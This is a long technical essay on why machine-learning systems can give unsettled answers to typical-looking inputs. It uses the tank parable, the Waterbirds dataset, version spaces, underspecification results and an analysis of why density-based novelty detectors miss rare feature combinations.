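# Typical-looking inputs on which hypotheses that fit the data disagree

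## Familiar inputs with unsettled answers

Machine learning systems work out a rule from examples and then apply it to new cases. They often fail on strange cases, such as an image from a broken camera or an animal of a kind absent from the examples, so engineers commonly use a filter that holds back whatever looks unfamiliar. But some troublesome inputs look familiar, because each of their features is common in the examples and only the combination is rare or missing. Several rules may fit the examples equally well and still give different answers to such an input, so the examples do not settle which answer is right.

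The usual illustration is a story about tanks. In the version told by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well after so little training that the researchers grew suspicious. They checked the photographs and found that every Soviet tank stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

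Every label in the story was correct, but the training photographs included only two of the four possible pairings of tank and weather. "Judge by the tank" and "judge by the light" gave the same answer on every photograph, and they differ only on a Soviet tank under cloud or an American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues want a learner that notices the missing combination (no Soviet tanks on cloudy days) and asks the user about it, rather than one that guesses right on those pictures. If the user labels a sunlit tank as American, that one answer rules out judging by the light.

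They also want the learner to query the user only when necessary, which is much of the difficulty. The queries must also be about the right thing. A learner that has already settled on brightness as the concept, and is only trying to locate the boundary, may send the user grey images of medium brightness and learn nothing about tanks.

Taylor and colleagues call the story a parable, and it should be treated as one. They credit it to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who in 1992 called it a legend and told it differently, with tanks behind trees in one set of pictures and empty woods in the other. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, traces it to a probable origin in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk whether a network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay reports finding no evidence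 that it had, and describes the general problem as real but exaggerated.

The same essay does contain a true case. The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The resulting classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map (a picture of which parts of an image affect the answer) showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

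### The Waterbirds images

Researchers prefer to measure on a case they can control. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one called Waterbirds, the running example here, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while the rest have the other background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) list the four resulting groups in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*.

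| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of 4,795 | Answer of "judge by the background" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Right |

A rule that classifies the bird by the scenery alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images (3,498 + 1,057), or 95.0%.

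Some vocabulary is easiest to attach to this table. The *training distribution* is the source from which the training images come, with its particular proportions of birds and backgrounds. A *hypothesis* is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input, including inputs nobody has seen yet; a trained network is one hypothesis. If it agrees with the training labels, exactly or up to a stated error tolerance, it is a *fitting hypothesis*. The bird is the *core feature*, the one the designers want the answer to depend on. The background is a *spurious feature*: it goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The 240 images on which bird and background point to different answers make up the *minority group*. (Many papers count them as two groups, one for each kind of bird.)

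Whether "judge by the background" fits the Waterbirds data depends on how many errors are acceptable. It fits if a 6% error rate is allowed. Requiring no errors would exclude it, but would also exclude a rule that identifies every bird correctly, because Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, as LaBonte and colleagues note. The tolerance stops mattering once the minority group is removed. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, ran part of their experiments on only the other 4,555 images, and the background rule makes no mistakes on those. This is the same problem as in the tank story, but in a real dataset.

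Real networks do rely on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% when the four groups were weighted by their proportions in the training set, but it was only 60.0% on the worst group. Even a perfect fit does not rule out reliance on the background, because the rule "judge by the background, except for these 240 pictures" also fits the training set perfectly but misclassifies every new exception.

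Using their own training recipe, Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% accuracy on the worst group from standard training. When they trained without the minority images, this fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose model that processes images and text, without training it on Waterbirds. When instructed to ignore the background, it reached 70.6% on its worst group and 86.5% overall.

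Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure, so Waterbirds cannot show how common such pairings are in naturally occurring data. It does provide a case where the core feature, the spurious feature and the exceptions are all recorded.

### Resemblance and settled answers

We can ask whether a new picture of a mallard in a bamboo forest resembles the training data. We can also ask whether the training data settle its answer, meaning that the plausible hypotheses that fit the data agree on it. An input on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree is a *disputed input*, which the next section defines precisely.

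The mallard resembles the training data fairly closely, since the training set contains mallards, bamboo, and even a few dozen waterbirds on land. But its answer is unsettled for anyone who still considers the background rule plausible, because the bird rule and the background rule give it different labels. An input can also be unfamiliar and have a settled answer. A gull over a stormy sea at night might look like nothing in the training set, whose water scenes are lakes and oceans from an ordinary photograph collection, yet both rules label it a waterbird. What follows concerns inputs like the mallard, which resemble the training data but have unsettled answers.

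The distinction matters because many safeguards check only whether an input resembles the training data. A *novelty detector* is a filter that flags inputs too unlike that data. An input is *typical-looking* if a stated detector, at a stated threshold, does not flag it. The phrase has no fixed meaning unless both the detector and the threshold are given. A later section covers how detectors compute their scores. When the detector flags an input, the system can *abstain*, meaning it declines to answer or act, and often hands the case to a person.

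Research on abstention goes back to 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls them novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar to anything in training. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model fails to capture the true relation between input and answer. The survey gives two causes for this failure, and more data would fix neither. The classes may overlap, so that identical-looking inputs have different answers, or the true rule may be one the model can't represent, as when a straight line has to separate classes with a curved border.

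The mallard in the bamboo fits none of this comfortably. Its two features are familiar, and its class does not overlap with the other one, since any birdwatcher can name it. A modern network can surely represent the rule "judge by the bird". More data would help a great deal if it were the right data, since a few thousand waterbirds on land would contradict the background rule. The survey's general definition of ambiguity rejection is broad enough to stretch to this case, but the reasons it gives for ambiguity are different. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty rejection as applying where there was "little or no training data", which leaves open whether 56 images in 4,795 count as little.

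Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a design in which a separate filter decides whether to pass an input to the model. Engineers can add such a filter to any existing model, and it is easy to see why the system declined a case. But the survey notes that designers typically use the filter only to detect novelty, because it relies on just the input and the training set. It doesn't use the competing hypotheses, so it can't directly detect that they disagree.

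A check for novelty can catch some ambiguous inputs. Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the agenda with the tanks, gives an example in a 2016 conference talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She describes a cat detector whose training images show only house cats and dogs. The images may not settle whether wild cats count as cats, and Taylor would like the classifier to report that the case is ambiguous. A decent novelty detector might well catch a lion, because a lion looks different from every house cat and every dog. The Soviet tank under cloud is a harder test because it differs from the training pictures only in its pairing of tank and weather.

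### Where the problem comes from

MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley that works on keeping very capable AI systems to their operators' intentions, had named the problem before the tank example was used to illustrate it. It announced its first technical agenda in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In that agenda, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein imagine a system that learns what people value from labelled scenes, with happy humans marked good and needlessly suffering humans marked bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things acting happy are good. A system with that rule might build cheerful animatronic puppets, which no label in its training set would rule out.

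Soares and Fallenstein called the task of finding dimensions that the training data neglect, and asking the operators about them, *ambiguity identification*. The questions they had in mind resemble earlier training data but differ along the ambiguous dimension, so they come close to being typical-looking disputed inputs. One difficulty they saw is that people care about some neglected dimensions far more than others. For example, it matters a great deal whether the human-shaped things are human, but hardly at all whether there is a breeze. A system that asked about every neglected dimension would wear out its operators, so Soares and Fallenstein hoped that an intelligent system could use some of its intelligence to tell which questions are worth asking.

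The agenda with the tanks followed in July 2016, when MIRI committed about half of its research time to it in *New paper* (2016). Taylor and colleagues had severe standards in mind, such as a guarantee that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes. A rule that is right 95% of the time would fail that standard. One of their eight problems, *inductive ambiguity identification*, is the 2014 problem under a slightly longer name. The task is to get a system to detect and report inputs whose classification the training data leave badly underdetermined. They consider the underlying technical challenge the same as that of "robustness to distributional change", a problem from another 2016 agenda, for which one proposed remedy is to detect novelty and then behave cautiously. Equating the two seems hasty for their own tank example, where detecting novelty helps only if the detector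 responds to new pairings of old features.

*Conservative concepts*, a separate entry on the list, addresses the worry that a system might meet the letter of its goal with a very unusual example. A system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and told to make a screwdriver might produce an extremely tiny one, because tiny ones are cheap. Taylor and colleagues want the system's concept of "screwdriver" to exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. They expect good anomaly detection to help, though they are not sure that "conservative concept" names a single natural thing.

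They also suggest a way to get from one problem to the other, by defining the conservative concept as the set of instances that are "unambiguously positive". Under this definition, a Soviet tank under cloud stays outside the concept "Soviet tank" until somebody labels a picture that rules out the brightness rule. If the concept instead excludes only atypical instances, the same tank may be included.

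## When two hypotheses fit the data and still disagree

Whether an input is disputed depends on which rules are under consideration. Call the full collection of them H, the *hypothesis class*. It might contain every straight line that could separate two groups of points, or every possible setting of the weights in a neural network. The training data are n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses in H that get every training label right:

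V₀ = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i}

The term comes from *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which describes a method that keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and deletes any rule that a new example contradicts.

A single wrong label can expel the correct rule from the version space, so in practice researchers usually allow some errors. Write err(h) for the share of training labels that h gets wrong, and r for the *error tolerance*. The looser set is

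Vᵣ = {h in H : err(h) ≤ r}

Any set G of hypotheses has a *region of disagreement*, which contains every input on which at least two members of G give different answers:

DIS(G) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in G}

The notation DIS follows *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017), which measures the tolerance from the error of a reference hypothesis instead of from zero. Every member of V₀ also belongs to Vᵣ, so raising the tolerance can enlarge but not shrink the region of disagreement.

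Suppose G contains just two rules, "judge by the bird" and "judge by the background". Its region of disagreement is every possible picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The training data determine the answers there only if they rule out one of the rules.

### How a wrong rule survives training

The table compares those two rules with the patched rule from the previous section, "judge by the background, except for these 240 pictures". The table treats every Waterbirds label as correct.

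| Rule | Errors on the 4,555 images where bird and background match | Errors on all 4,795 images | Answer for a new waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the bird | 0 | 0 | Waterbird |
| Judge by the background | 0 | 240 (5.0%) | Landbird |
| Background, except for these 240 images | 0 | 0 | Landbird |

The background rule is hardest to rule out when the training set has no separating cases. On the 4,555 matching images, both it and the bird rule belong to V₀. If a share p of all inputs would separate two rules, a random sample of n inputs misses them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample the size of Waterbirds, that probability is below 1% if one input in 1,000 is a separating case, but about 62% if one in 10,000 is. These figures assume random sampling. Dietterich's students instead photographed their insects one class at a time, and more pictures from the same sessions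 would not have separated the insects from the bubbles.

Sometimes the cases that would separate two hypotheses have not happened yet. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemic forecasting. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so forecasters can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A β of 0.2 per day with a ten-day infection gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 1.1 with a one-day infection. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 0.4% at the peak of the second. Later data would separate the two, but forecasters need a prediction before those data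 arrive.

A wrong rule can also remain when the data include separating cases, if those cases lower its accuracy too little to rule it out, as with the background rule on the full Waterbirds set. Training can have the same effect as a generous tolerance for error. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with a strong penalty on large weights, which kept it from fitting the training set perfectly. It classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. That percentage corresponds to 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and misclassifying the other 36 lowered overall training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points. On new images from its worst group, the network was right 21.3% of the time.

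Requiring zero training errors doesn't solve the problem, because a network can memorise the exceptions. A rule patched this way is absurd as a theory of birds, but it still belongs to V₀.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, propose that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that relies on the background has to memorise 240 Waterbirds images. A model that relies on the bird has to memorise every image on which it misreads the bird, which is 384 images if it misreads 8% of them. Training would then favour the background because it requires less memorisation, even though it is the wrong feature.

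They proved a version of this for a simplified linear model in which the spurious feature is much clearer than the core feature and the minority group is small. They also tested models of different sizes on Waterbirds, giving the minority groups extra weight in training. The best small model, which could not fit every training image, had an error of 26.6% on its worst group. Models large enough to fit every image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

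To memorise examples, a model also needs some detail that identifies each one. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. When the examples had no individual detail, their model first used the spurious feature, and its errors on the minority then pushed it towards the core feature. When each example carried its own random noise, the model used that noise to memorise the minority. Its training error reached zero, so no errors remained to push it towards the core feature. For Waterbirds, they estimated how much a network's confidence in the correct label for a training image depends on having trained on that image. The dependence was stronger for minority images, as expected if the network memorises them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls the phenomenon "spurious memorization".

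Real networks fall between the bird rule and the patched rule. The one that Sagawa and colleagues trained to fit its training data perfectly still got 60.0% of its worst group right. Testing on fresh data reveals the memorising but may not eliminate the patched rule. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, the patched rule should score about 95% on it, just like the plain background rule, so whether it is eliminated again depends on the tolerance.

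### Which rules count as plausible

So far the hypotheses have been a few rules that make some sense. If we admit every rule that fits, the region of disagreement becomes useless. Imagine pictures so simple that they show only a kind of bird and a kind of background. There are four possible pictures and sixteen ways to label them. Training data that include only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land leave four rules:

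- judge by the bird;
- judge by the background;
- answer "waterbird" only if both bird and background suggest it;
- answer "waterbird" if either does.

On each of the two missing pairings, two of these rules answer "waterbird" and two answer "landbird".

Vidal's lecture slide *Unbiased Learner* states the even split as a general result: if H contains every possible rule, exactly half of the fitting hypotheses give each answer on every unseen example. Reversing a fitting rule's answer on one unseen input gives another rule that still fits, so the fitting rules come in pairs that disagree on that input. This applies even to a typical input, such as a new mallard on an ordinary lake. Riddle (1999) concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it hasn't seen.

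Large neural networks have much the same problem. Bayat and colleagues note that earlier research showed these networks can fit even random labels. Suppose a network can fit any labelling of the 4,795 training images plus one new image. Then some setting of its weights fits the training labels and classifies the new image as a waterbird, and another fits them equally well and classifies it as a landbird. This is why the definition of a disputed input refers to *plausible* hypotheses. The main difficulty is choosing P, the set of plausible hypotheses. Given P, the disputed inputs are DIS(P ∩ Vᵣ), the region of disagreement among the rules that are plausible and fit the data.

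One option is to keep only rules with short descriptions. This removes most arbitrary reversals, since making an exception for one mallard lengthens a rule's description. But keeping only the simplest rule would be a mistake, because it could easily be the background rule. *MaskTune* (2022) notes a suggestion that neural networks generalise well because they favour simple functions, and adds that the same tendency can hurt them when conditions change.

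Preferring the simpler hypothesis does not necessarily exclude the patched rule either. Specifying which 240 of the 4,795 images are exceptions takes about 1,370 bits, or 171 bytes. If a program that recognises waterbirds has to be more than 171 bytes longer than one that recognises water, the patched rule is simpler. The comparison also depends on the programming language.

A *prior* gives each hypothesis a starting weight instead of classing it as plausible or implausible. Suppose we start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the background rule over the bird rule, and assume that whichever rule is correct predicts 99% of the labels. Pictures on which the two rules agree leave the odds at 9 to 1, however many we collect. A single picture of a waterbird on land, labelled "waterbird", shifts the odds by a factor of 99, to 11 to 1 in favour of the bird rule. We could call an input disputed when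 the hypotheses behind each answer hold more than a chosen share of the total weight.

This tolerates occasional wrong labels, but the result depends on how good the starting weights are. With equal weights on every possible rule, the rules again split evenly on all unseen inputs. If the bird rule starts with almost no weight, the mallard in the bamboo forest will count as settled even though the answer is wrong.

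We could instead restrict P to concepts that a person might have had in mind, which comes closest to the tank story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the agenda with the tanks, distinguishes finding the boundary of one idea, as the learner that asks about grey images does, from noticing that the examples fit more than one plausible idea of what the user meant.

The two tasks use different sets of hypotheses. A family of background rules might differ only in how much water a picture must show to count as a water scene. These rules disagree on beaches and marshes, but they all call a mallard deep in a bamboo forest a landbird. That picture becomes disputed only when we add the bird rule. An algorithm could therefore find the background rules' entire region of disagreement without ever querying the user about the mallard.

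Nobody has a complete list of human concepts, and people may overlook the feature that matters, as with the bubbles around the insects. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses a weaker restriction that needs no such list. It favours models whose answers depend on the ways natural images vary rather than on isolated pixels. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate that variation. The resulting rules may still make no sense to a person.

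I don't expect one choice of P to suit every purpose, so anyone who claims that an input is disputed should state the hypothesis class, the tolerance and the test of plausibility.

### Bad labels, ambiguous pictures and adversarial changes

An answer can be doubtful or wrong even when plausible rules agree on it. In the Waterbirds dataset, *MaskTune* reports that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) suggests how this could happen. It marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. The likely cause is a text search for "tern", which also matches "Eastern" and "Western".

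The bird rule and the background rule both correctly call a meadowlark in a forest a landbird, although it is labeled otherwise. If no other rule is plausible, the input is not disputed. But label errors make disputes harder to resolve, because tolerating them means accepting rules that don't match every label, and these may again include the background rule.

Other Waterbirds images are themselves ambiguous. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image may show both a pasted-in landbird and a waterbird from the original photograph. The right training data could settle how to classify the mallard in the bamboo forest, but more data would not settle which of these two birds the question is about.

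*MaskTune* corrected the mislabelled species in Waterbirds and removed the images with both kinds of bird. Standard training then reached 80.8% on the worst group, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Differences in training and model selection may explain a good part of this improvement, since Bayat and colleagues list results of 66.4% and 72.6% for standard training on Waterbirds, depending on whether group labels were available for choosing the final model.

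The training data can also favour the wrong rule outright. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may carry information that isn't in the picture of the skin, so a rule that uses them can fit the training data better than any rule that doesn't. If the tolerance is small enough, the rule the designers want is not in Vᵣ. The problem then is a bias in the data, and the hypotheses that fit may all agree.

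*Adversarial perturbations* are small changes, often invisible to people, that an attacker designs to make a model fail. A photo of a mallard in a bamboo forest can arise without an attacker, but the two problems overlap. In a simple mathematical model of a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small shift designed against one trained model could triple its error while barely affecting another that was just as accurate on ordinary data. The shifted inputs are disputed if both models count as plausible. If P contains only the bird rule and the background rule, an invisible change to the pixels creates no dispute, because it changes neither the bird nor the background.

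### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Researchers cannot inspect every hypothesis that fits the data, so they usually train a small set of networks, T, and compare their answers. If every network in T is plausible and fits within the tolerance, any input on which they disagree is disputed. But an input can also be disputed when all the networks in T agree on it. For example, ten networks trained on the 4,555 matching Waterbirds images might all learn to use the background and wrongly classify the mallard in the bamboo forest as a landbird.

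D'Amour and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that equally accurate networks can differ. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with similar accuracy on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The set of such models resembles Vᵣ, but is defined by held-out error instead of training error.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They were interchangeable by the usual measure, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images, which averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

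The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test set does not check. When they heavily pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose about 24-fold, to 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. The researchers also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. On average, two copies disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary test images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images.

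The networks were right on only 25.9% of ObjectNet, and with so many categories to choose from, two inaccurate networks will often make different errors. So their high rate of disagreement does not mean that half of the images separate two sensible rules.

Two copies can also agree and both be wrong. They agreed on 84.0% of the ordinary images, but both can have been right on at most 75.9%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 8% of the images, though some of those may be errors in the labels. On ObjectNet, the same calculation gives at least 23%. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a "conservative indicator" of what training leaves open, because changing the seed explores only some of the possible models.

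Heavily pixelated photographs look damaged, so a novelty detector might well flag them. Another of their experiments used ordinary sentences. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then trained each copy further in 20 separate runs to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models gave ratings that correlated well with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their scores on the main task were a poor guide to how strongly they relied on gender.

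More training data reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on about 300 million images. Pairs disagreed on 6.4% of the ordinary ImageNet test images and 25.3% of ObjectNet. The models date from 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment is still useful because it holds the data and training method fixed and shows that ordinary test accuracy doesn't determine some important behaviour.

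Teney and colleagues built on this work in 2022 and tried to measure underspecification. Their measure is the share of the hypothesis class made up of models that fit both the training and the validation data but almost always disagree with one another on data from a different source. Taken literally, this is too strict for yes-or-no questions, because at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so no more than two models can almost always disagree.

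Teney and colleagues' practical findings are more useful. They found that different random starting points do not always produce significantly different models, which supports D'Amour and colleagues' caution about relying on them. They therefore added a training term that encourages models to differ, an approach covered in a later section. In one test, they trained three models to answer questions about photographs. The models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the images. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) is a recent proposal aimed at the same problem.

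## Why density-based novelty detectors pass these inputs

Novelty detectors often fail to give rare combinations of features a low score. If they scored such combinations low reliably, they would catch the mallard in the bamboo forest even when every trained network agreed on the answer, because they don't rely on comparing hypotheses. A small calculation shows why they fail.

### Scoring an input by its density

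A density-based detector uses a model fitted to the training inputs without their labels. The model gives every input x a *probability density* p(x). The probability that an input lands in a small region around x is roughly p(x) times the region's volume. The model may be a few bell curves (Gaussians) or a large neural network.

The detector scores a new input x by the natural logarithm of its density, p(x). Scores are measured in *nats*, and a difference of one nat means a factor of about 2.7 in density. Engineers set a threshold so that a small share of the training inputs, often 5%, score below it. The detector flags any new input that scores below this threshold.

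Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this recipe involves an easily missed choice. Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability under a bell curve. One could cut off both tails, one tail, or a thin slice from the middle. Keeping the region of highest density fits the intuition that anomalies are improbable, but the data don't require it.

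The minority group in Waterbirds is 5.0% of the training set, so a density-based novelty detector that flags 5% of inputs could in principle flag that group and almost nothing else.

### Four clouds of birds

Suppose each picture is a point in a space of D dimensions, and the four Waterbirds groups form four round clouds. The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Each cloud is a Gaussian with a variance of one in every direction.
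- The centres are so far apart that the clouds do not overlap.
- The clouds have the same proportions as the groups in the training set.
- The detector has the exact density, with no estimation error.

Take a picture from a group that makes up a share w of the data, at a distance r from the centre of its cloud. Its score is

log p(x) = log w − r²/2 − (D/2) log 2π

The last term is the same for every picture. The first term lowers the score of pictures from rarer groups. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, so a waterbird on land scores log(3,498/56), or 4.1 nats, lower than a landbird on land at the same distance from the centre.

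Within a group, the middle term varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of √(D/2) nats, or 1 nat in two dimensions and about 22 nats in 1,000. Compared with that variation, a handicap of 4.1 nats is large in two dimensions but trivial in 1,000. The table gives the share of each group that the detector flags when it flags 5% of all pictures.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of r²/2 | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
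|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 nats | 2% | 6% | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.2 nats | 3% | 7% | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 7.1 nats | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 22.4 nats | 5% | 5% | 6% | 7% |

In two dimensions, the threshold is 4.04 nats below the peak of the largest cloud. The peak of the rarest cloud is 4.13 nats below that of the largest, so the detector flags even the most average waterbird on land. In 1,000 dimensions, it passes about 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Even a colour picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 dimensions.

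The result in two dimensions also depends on the threshold. If the detector flags 4% of all pictures instead of 5%, it catches 86% of the waterbirds on land, and if it flags 1%, it catches 21%.

Correlations between pixels don't change these figures as long as all four clouds have the same shape. The assumption of equal spread matters much more. If the waterbirds on land vary 5% more than the other groups in each of the 1,000 dimensions (a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1), their density falls by another 49 nats and the detector flags roughly 70% of them. If they vary 5% less, it flags fewer than one in 1,000. In a high-dimensional space, the score depends much more on how varied a group's members are than on how rare the group is.

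A detector that uses the exact density does better when the combination is missing from the training data altogether. If the training data contain no waterbirds on land, the exact density is practically zero for all such pictures, and the detector flags them. It could therefore have caught the Soviet tank under a cloudy sky. But engineers have to estimate the density, and the estimate may be too high for the missing combination.

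Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, show that a fitted model can give high density to regions without data even when it has exactly the right form. They drew data from 20 well-separated Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions and fitted five Gaussian mixtures with 20 components each. Each model used only about 12 of its components, and so gave high density to the empty space between clouds. Only about 40% of the samples drawn from the fitted models were typical of the true distribution. They propose fitting several models and flagging any input that is atypical under at least one of them.

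A model can also assign probability to combinations missing from its training data if it treats features as independent. Among the 4,555 Waterbirds images where bird and background match, 23.2% of the birds are waterbirds and 76.8% of the backgrounds are land. A model that multiplies these shares predicts that waterbirds on land make up 17.8% of all images, although the training set contains none.

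### Typical sets and distances between features

A second kind of test starts from the fact that a high-dimensional Gaussian is densest at its centre, but almost no samples fall near it. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, about 95% of samples lie between 30 and 33 units from the centre. A picture at the exact centre would therefore be extremely unusual but get the best possible density score.

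A *typical-set test* therefore flags inputs whose log density is too far from the average in either direction. This catches the picture at the centre but doesn't help with the waterbirds on land. With the same four clouds in 1,000 dimensions and the same 5% budget, it flags about 5% of them. Testing in batches would reduce the noise, but even a batch of 56 waterbirds on land would be flagged only about a quarter of the time.

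The other common variant replaces the pixels with *features*, the numbers that a trained classifier computes just before its answer. The usual score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

Suppose the network's features record only the background. A waterbird on land has the same features as a landbird on land, so its image falls in the middle of the landbird cluster. If the features record only the bird, the image falls in the middle of the waterbird cluster. The image looks typical to a density-based detector in both cases, although the network misclassifies it in the first and classifies it correctly in the second. The detector can flag the unusual pairing only if the features record both the bird and the background.

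Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this weakness is built into the approach. Training a classifier teaches it features that separate its training classes, but doesn't require it to learn others. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could distinguish dogs from those classes. A randomly chosen dog got a more unusual score than a randomly chosen training-class image 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

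### The same birds in different units

Changing the features can change which inputs look unusual, even when no information is lost. Suppose a bird's height in a picture is equally likely to be anything up to 100 pixels. The density of the height is flat, so a detector that uses it gives every bird the same score.

Suppose we now record each bird's area, taking it to be proportional to the square of its height. Squaring spreads out the large values, which lowers their density, so a detector that flags the 5% of birds with the lowest density will flag those taller than 95 pixels. If we record the logarithm of the height instead, the small values spread out, and the detector flags birds shorter than 5 pixels. Height, area and log height all carry the same information about a bird, since each can be calculated from the others.

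The general rule for a reversible change of units z = f(x) in one dimension is

density of z = (density of x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale at x. Le Lan and Dinh use the many-dimensional version to prove that some reversible change of coordinates will produce almost any ranking of inputs we like. In two or more dimensions, one can even swap the scores of an ordinary point and an odd one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Both results also apply to the typical-set test on single inputs.

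Density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles failed to flag pictures of house numbers, and many researchers blamed inaccuracies in the models. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even a perfect density model can't guarantee reliable anomaly detection without further assumptions about what counts as an anomaly.

The paper's proof rules out a guarantee that detectors will work, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. The paper largely concedes the objection that nobody designs coordinates to fool a detector. Arbitrary choices do enter ordinary data, though, for example when manufacturers tune cameras or researchers shrink images.

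They also give an example with plain pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread over a wide range, and about one in 1,000 is a shade of white within a narrow range. The white pixels are rare, but their shades are so close together that their density equals that of the black ones. The detector passes the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey. It could pass a minority group for the same reason if the group's members closely resemble one another.

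Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. They fitted Gaussians to a network's features for ImageNet photographs, then made the fit worse by replacing the measured spread of the features with a generic one. Detection of new kinds of image improved steadily as the fit got worse. Their explanation is that p(x) measures how common x is among familiar inputs, but the detector should also take account of how common x would be among unfamiliar ones.

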